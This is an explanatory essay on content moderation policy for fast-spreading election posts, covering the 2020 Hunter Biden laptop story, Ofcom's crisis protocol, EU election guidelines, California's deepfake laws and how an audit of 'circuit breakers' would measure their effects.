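Meta and Google already check ads before running them, mostly with software, and require political advertisers to disclose realistic AI content. The total in the Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) covers only four companies. There are too many ads for people to review each one carefully, but a platform can rank them by budget and harm, as it would rank posts by expected views and harm, and assign its reviewers to the few that could reach millions. It would have to review an ad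 again when the budget rises, because an advertiser could get a $100 ad approved and then spend $100,000 on it.

Federal law, by contrast, forbids broadcast television stations to censor a candidate's own ads, so a station could not refuse the Paxton ad even if its staff thought it deceptive. Stations can refuse ads from outside groups, such as the one that attacked El-Sayed.

An ad's budget also predicts only its paid views. Paxton's campaign posted its Talarico ad on X as well, where supporters could share it for free. To predict the unpaid views, a platform has to measure how fast the post spreads.

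## Rules and safeguards for slowing posts before they are verified

A virality circuit breaker temporarily limits the amplification of a fast-spreading post while someone reviews it. The main objection is that genuine news also spreads fast. Among the articles Tokita and colleagues followed, a limit based only on speed would mostly have slowed accurate ones. Such a limit could also delay urgent reports, such as news of an attack, and someone could buy enough fake views to trigger it on a true post.

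Supporters can reply that the limit is brief and that speed need not be the only condition. Under the invented figures used earlier, pausing a post was worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If 100 posts an hour pass the speed threshold and four are harmful, the chance is only 4%, so speed alone doesn't justify a pause. But if a reviewer glances at the captions and rules out 80 posts as very unlikely to hurt anyone, leaving all four harmful posts among the other 20, the chance rises to 20%. The case for a pause then depends on the reviewer's quick judgment, and in October 2020 two companies made that kind of judgment badly.

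### The Hunter Biden story

On 14 October 2020, 20 days before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, had supposedly left at a repair shop in Delaware. One email suggested that Hunter had introduced his father to an adviser at Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company that was paying Hunter. The newspaper got the emails from Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer.

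A Facebook spokesman said the same day that fact-checkers could review the story and that Facebook was reducing its distribution in the meantime. Twitter stopped users from posting the link, even in private messages, citing its rules on hacked material and private information. It also locked the newspaper's account.

Neither company had evidence that the emails were fake. They had reason to be suspicious, since Russian hackers had leaked Democrats' emails in 2016 and the FBI had warned platforms to expect something similar. *The New York Times* later reported that the *Post* journalist who wrote most of the article had kept his name off it because he doubted the material. But the FBI had held the laptop since December 2019.

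Twitter changed its rule on hacked material within two days and let users share the link, but it kept the newspaper's account locked until 30 October. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told Congress in 2021 that blocking the story had been a "total mistake". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2022 that Facebook's demotion had lasted five to seven days and that nobody had been able to say the story was false. In a 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, he wrote that Facebook shouldn't have demoted the story, and that Meta no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

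A pause on the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop until someone had established authenticity would have lasted well past the 2020 election. In March 2022, 17 months after the story was published, *The Washington Post* reported that two forensic experts had verified nearly 22,000 of the laptop's emails but could not verify most of its data. Even a one-week pause is long, because most Facebook posts get nearly all their attention within a week.

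The restrictions may also have publicised the story. Zignal Labs, a media analysis company, found that shares of the article on Twitter rose from about 5,500 every 15 minutes to about 10,000 after the block. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since the story was only hours old.

Staff imposed both restrictions because of a suspicion about one article from one newspaper, not because of how fast it was spreading. A speed threshold would probably have caught the article too, along with the other big political stories that day. That would have been more even-handed, but it would have slowed more news.

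### Ofcom's crisis protocol

British rules are based on conditions across a whole service rather than how fast one post spreads. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on 9 June, defines a crisis as an exceptional situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have resulted from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children on the service. Local emergencies can qualify, as can events abroad that threaten public safety in the UK.

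The measures apply to services where users see what other users post. Large services, which Ofcom generally defines as those with more than seven million monthly UK users, are covered if they have at least a medium risk of terrorism, hate, foreign interference, or harassment, stalking, threats and abuse. Smaller services are covered if the risk is high. Parallel measures protect children from abusive, hateful and violent content. Companies assess their own risk, so coverage depends partly on their honesty.

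A company within scope should write a protocol that covers the following points:

- The indicators it will monitor for signs of a crisis. Ofcom's examples include police information, news reports, warnings from other services, and a jump in complaints or rule-breaking posts.
- A crisis response team with people senior enough to make quick decisions.
- The measures the team will use, such as moving moderators to the crisis, searching for keywords, or having people look through trending and viral posts.

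Large services should also open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them during a crisis. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if it lasts longer, the company should record its key decisions and assess whether the protocol worked. Ofcom can demand to see that analysis, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

Looking through viral posts first is triage by spread, but Ofcom's examples don't include pausing the recommendation of posts that nobody has reviewed. The 90-day limit applies to the emergency arrangements, not to a company's restrictions on any one post.

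Several organisations, including the fact-checking charity Full Fact, wanted Ofcom to cover misinformation. Ofcom refused because its codes can deal only with illegal content and content harmful to children. Much lawful election deception is therefore outside the protocol. A domestic hoaxer's version of the fake Irish bulletin would probably not count. A Russian version might count as foreign interference, but only if the company had evidence of who was behind it, and it would also have to threaten public safety.

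The riots that followed the murders of three girls in Southport in 2024 prompted Ofcom to speed up this work. They also show how awkward the boundary between lawful and unlawful posts is. Much of the anger grew from a false claim that the attacker was an asylum seeker. A post that only repeated the claim may have been lawful, but posts urging people to attack asylum seekers were not.

Alexandros Antoniou of the University of Essex notes in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes* (2026) that Ofcom can't declare a crisis and that companies decide for themselves when their protocols apply. Ofcom accepted that moderators may make more mistakes when they have to work quickly.

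The measures were still awaiting parliamentary scrutiny when Ofcom published its decision, but they are now in force. The law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom issued them on 12 October and that they took effect on 2 November 2026. They are not mandatory. The technology department (DSIT) explains in its *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* that a company may meet its legal duties in another way if it can show that its own measures are as effective. The law treats a company that follows the code as having complied.

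#### Suspected illegal posts in recommendations

Ofcom came closer to a circuit breaker in a separate proposal. In June 2025, it proposed that platforms should not recommend material that showed signs of being illegal until someone had reviewed it (*Pushing platforms to go further*, 2025). That proposal referred to users in general, but the final decision, announced on 16 November 2026, refers only to children's recommendation feeds (*Online Safety*, 2026).

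The minister for online safety, Ian Murray, told Parliament that the measure would protect children from suspected illegal content "while it is assessed". Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measure takes effect 21 days after Ofcom then issues it (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). It can't apply before mid-January 2027.

This measure pauses posts before they are verified, but suspected illegality triggers it, so a post with ten views can qualify. It doesn't affect adults' feeds, so it would have done little about the election fakes described earlier even if they had been illegal.

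### Election guidelines in the EU and a deepfake law in California

The European Commission's election guidelines of March 2024 affect more lawful speech. The Commission wrote them under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. It recommended that these platforms put extra measures in place one to six months before a vote, keep them for at least a month afterwards, and have a way to respond quickly to incidents that could affect turnout or the result.

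The Commission suggested that platforms use clear and transparent methods to make disinformation less prominent in recommendations, such as posts that fact-checkers had found false and posts from accounts that had repeatedly spread disinformation. Both examples depend on an earlier finding, so they help little with a new post from an unknown account. The Commission also asked platforms to limit the amplification of deceptive AI-generated election content, which again requires someone to recognise such content.

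The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that does not follow them has to show the Commission that its own measures are equally effective. They had been in place for eight months when Romania voted in November 2024, and they did not stop the hidden promotion alleged there. The Commission's later proceedings against TikTok concern the underlying legal duty, so they may eventually clarify what a platform must do.

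California based its rules on authenticity instead. In September 2024, it enacted two laws on "materially deceptive" election media, meaning pictures, audio or video digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take them for an authentic record. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who knowingly distributed such media with malice. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label it around elections and to act on users' reports within 72 hours.

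Harm was also a criterion in both laws, for example harm to a candidate's reputation or chances. But neither law took account of spread or covered genuine footage with a false caption. Most posts would have finished spreading before the 72-hour deadline.

Christopher Kohls, who made a parody video with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025, he struck down both laws. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

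An American law that ordered platforms to slow fast-spreading posts would probably face similar problems. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a company's choices about what to include in a feed can be its own protected expression. A company may still slow such posts voluntarily.

| Rule | What brings a post under it | Lawful deception? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
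| Ofcom's crisis measures | A public-safety crisis and a surge in illegal content or content harmful to children | Mostly outside | In force since 2 November |
| Ofcom's measure on children's feeds | Suspected illegality | Outside | Before Parliament |
| Commission's election guidelines | A risk to an election | Included | Recommended, not binding |
| California's AB 2655 | Deceptive digital creation or alteration | Included if someone altered the media | Struck down in August 2025 |

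### Testing the safeguards

None of these rules settles how a platform should treat a fast-spreading post that may well be true. Companies and lawmakers have several safeguards, but most work less well in a fast-moving feed than their design suggests.

**Time limits.** Suppose X pauses a true post when half of its lifetime views are still to come, the pause blocks 60% of views while it lasts, and those views never return. With an 80-minute half-life, the post loses 12% of its lifetime views in a one-hour pause, 26% in a four-hour pause and 30% in a week-long pause. A one-day limit therefore protects a true post hardly better than a one-week limit. The limit has to be about an hour to make much difference.

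A short limit also releases harmful posts that nobody had time to check, so the platform should start only as many pauses as reviewers can resolve. Six reviewers who take ten minutes per post can check 36 an hour, so with a one-hour limit the platform should start no more than 36 pauses an hour. If it starts 200, more than 80% will lapse without a decision, after slowing true and false posts alike.

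Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must tell users why they demoted a post and let them complain. But these duties apply when a platform acts because a post is illegal or breaks its terms. A platform that paused a post only because it was spreading fast could argue that it had made neither finding, so platforms that use such circuit breakers should explicitly promise to notify users.

An appeal that takes a day can't restore the audience a post lost while it was slowed. Notice is more useful when the slowdown starts, because the author can still send evidence, and a newsroom may be able to explain within minutes how it confirmed a story. In 2020, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden and gave users who tried to post them almost no explanation. Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, called the lack of explanation unacceptable. But manipulators can also use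 immediate notice to learn where the threshold is, then split a post into copies that each spread more slowly.

A platform can apply the same threshold to every post, regardless of viewpoint, and still slow one party's posts more often because that party's supporters share faster or share more falsehoods. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found in a 2024 *Nature* paper that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Unequal totals are therefore weak evidence that a platform is biased.

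A better test for political bias compares the share of each side's paused posts that reviewers later clear. If they clear 70% of the paused posts from one side and 40% from the other, the platform is probably pausing the first side's posts on weaker evidence. The test fails if the reviewers themselves are biased, so people outside the company should recheck a sample with the authors' names removed, although many posts would still reveal their politics.

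*The Guardian* reported from leaked guidelines that Facebook gave popular news sites some protection from automatic demotion in 2020, and that moderators demoted the *Post* story by hand. An exemption that staff can override without giving a public reason does little to protect a newspaper during a dispute.

The European Media Freedom Act goes further. Since August 2025, very large platforms have had to give a recognised media outlet their reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, before restricting its content for breaking their terms. For most posts, a pause would no longer matter after 24 hours, so the rule comes close to fully exempting these outlets. The exceptions include illegal content and measures to reduce systemic risks, and a platform might try to justify a circuit breaker as one of those measures.

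Any exemption also requires a way to recognise publishers, because an impostor such as the account called RTÉ News AI would have claimed one. Under the EU law, outlets must declare that they are editorially independent and don't publish AI-generated material without human review, and platforms can check the declaration. That would probably exclude the impostor, but a bystander who films a real shooting would not qualify either.

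**Published logs.** The public learned piecemeal how Facebook had treated the *Post* story, from a spokesman's tweet, a leak, a podcast interview and a letter four years later. A log would have recorded the time of the demotion, the evidence, any contact with the government, and that the week ended without a verdict. The record of government contact matters for the British protocol too, but Ofcom only suggests that companies include their dealings with government and intelligence organisations in the post-crisis analysis, and it doesn't require publication. The Commission, by contrast, recommends that platforms publish a non-confidential version of their post-election reviews.

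A live log of paused posts would draw attention to them and help manipulators, so publishing each entry after about a week seems sensible. During an election campaign, a week may be too slow for a candidate who wants to complain before the vote. The log should also leave out details that identify victims of intimate images.

**Outside audit.** The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators can also demand regular figures. X has sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). But these figures leave out posts that nobody reported, and a company that writes its own report chooses much of what the regulator sees. Outsiders need their own access to the data, which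 platforms don't always give. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### What an audit would measure

An auditor would need four figures: false alarms, missed harms, time to action and views prevented. Suppose 100,000 posts on a platform each pass 10,000 views in a month. The platform pauses 2,000 of them, and reviewers later find that 600 were harmful and clear the other 1,400.

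False alarms made up 70% of the platform's pauses but slowed only about 1.4% of the legitimate posts that passed 10,000 views. An audit should publish both figures, because critics will quote the first and the company the second. It should also report how long the cleared posts waited.

The platform's own records don't show the harms it missed, so auditors have to estimate them from a random sample of the 98,000 posts it left alone. If they find five harmful posts in a sample of 1,000, the platform probably missed about 490 and caught 55% of the harmful total. But because five is a small number, the share it caught could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 79% by chance alone. A larger sample, weighted towards the posts with the most views, would narrow the range.

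An average time to action can make the platform look faster than it is if it is measured from when a user reports a post, since much of the delay comes before the report. The auditor should measure from the moment of posting and report what share of the eventual views came before the platform acted. The auditor should report the time from the pause to the reviewer's decision separately, because it measures how long true posts are delayed.

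To measure views averted, the platform could leave a random tenth of qualifying posts unpaused. If harmful posts average 30,000 further views when paused and 70,000 when not, each pause averts 40,000 views, or 24 million across the 600 harmful posts. If legitimate posts average 62,000 and 70,000, the 1,400 cleared posts lose 11.2 million views. Comparing these two totals is the most useful result of the audit, though someone still has to decide how many lost views of legitimate posts are acceptable to prevent one view of a harmful post.

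The experiment's untouched tenth would contain only about 67 harmful posts, and a single post with five million views would raise their average by about 75,000 views, more than the effect being measured. The auditor would have to combine many months of data or use a measure less sensitive to extreme cases. A platform also couldn't reasonably leave a threat of violence or a false polling date alone for an experiment, so the results would come from less dangerous posts and might not apply to the more dangerous ones.
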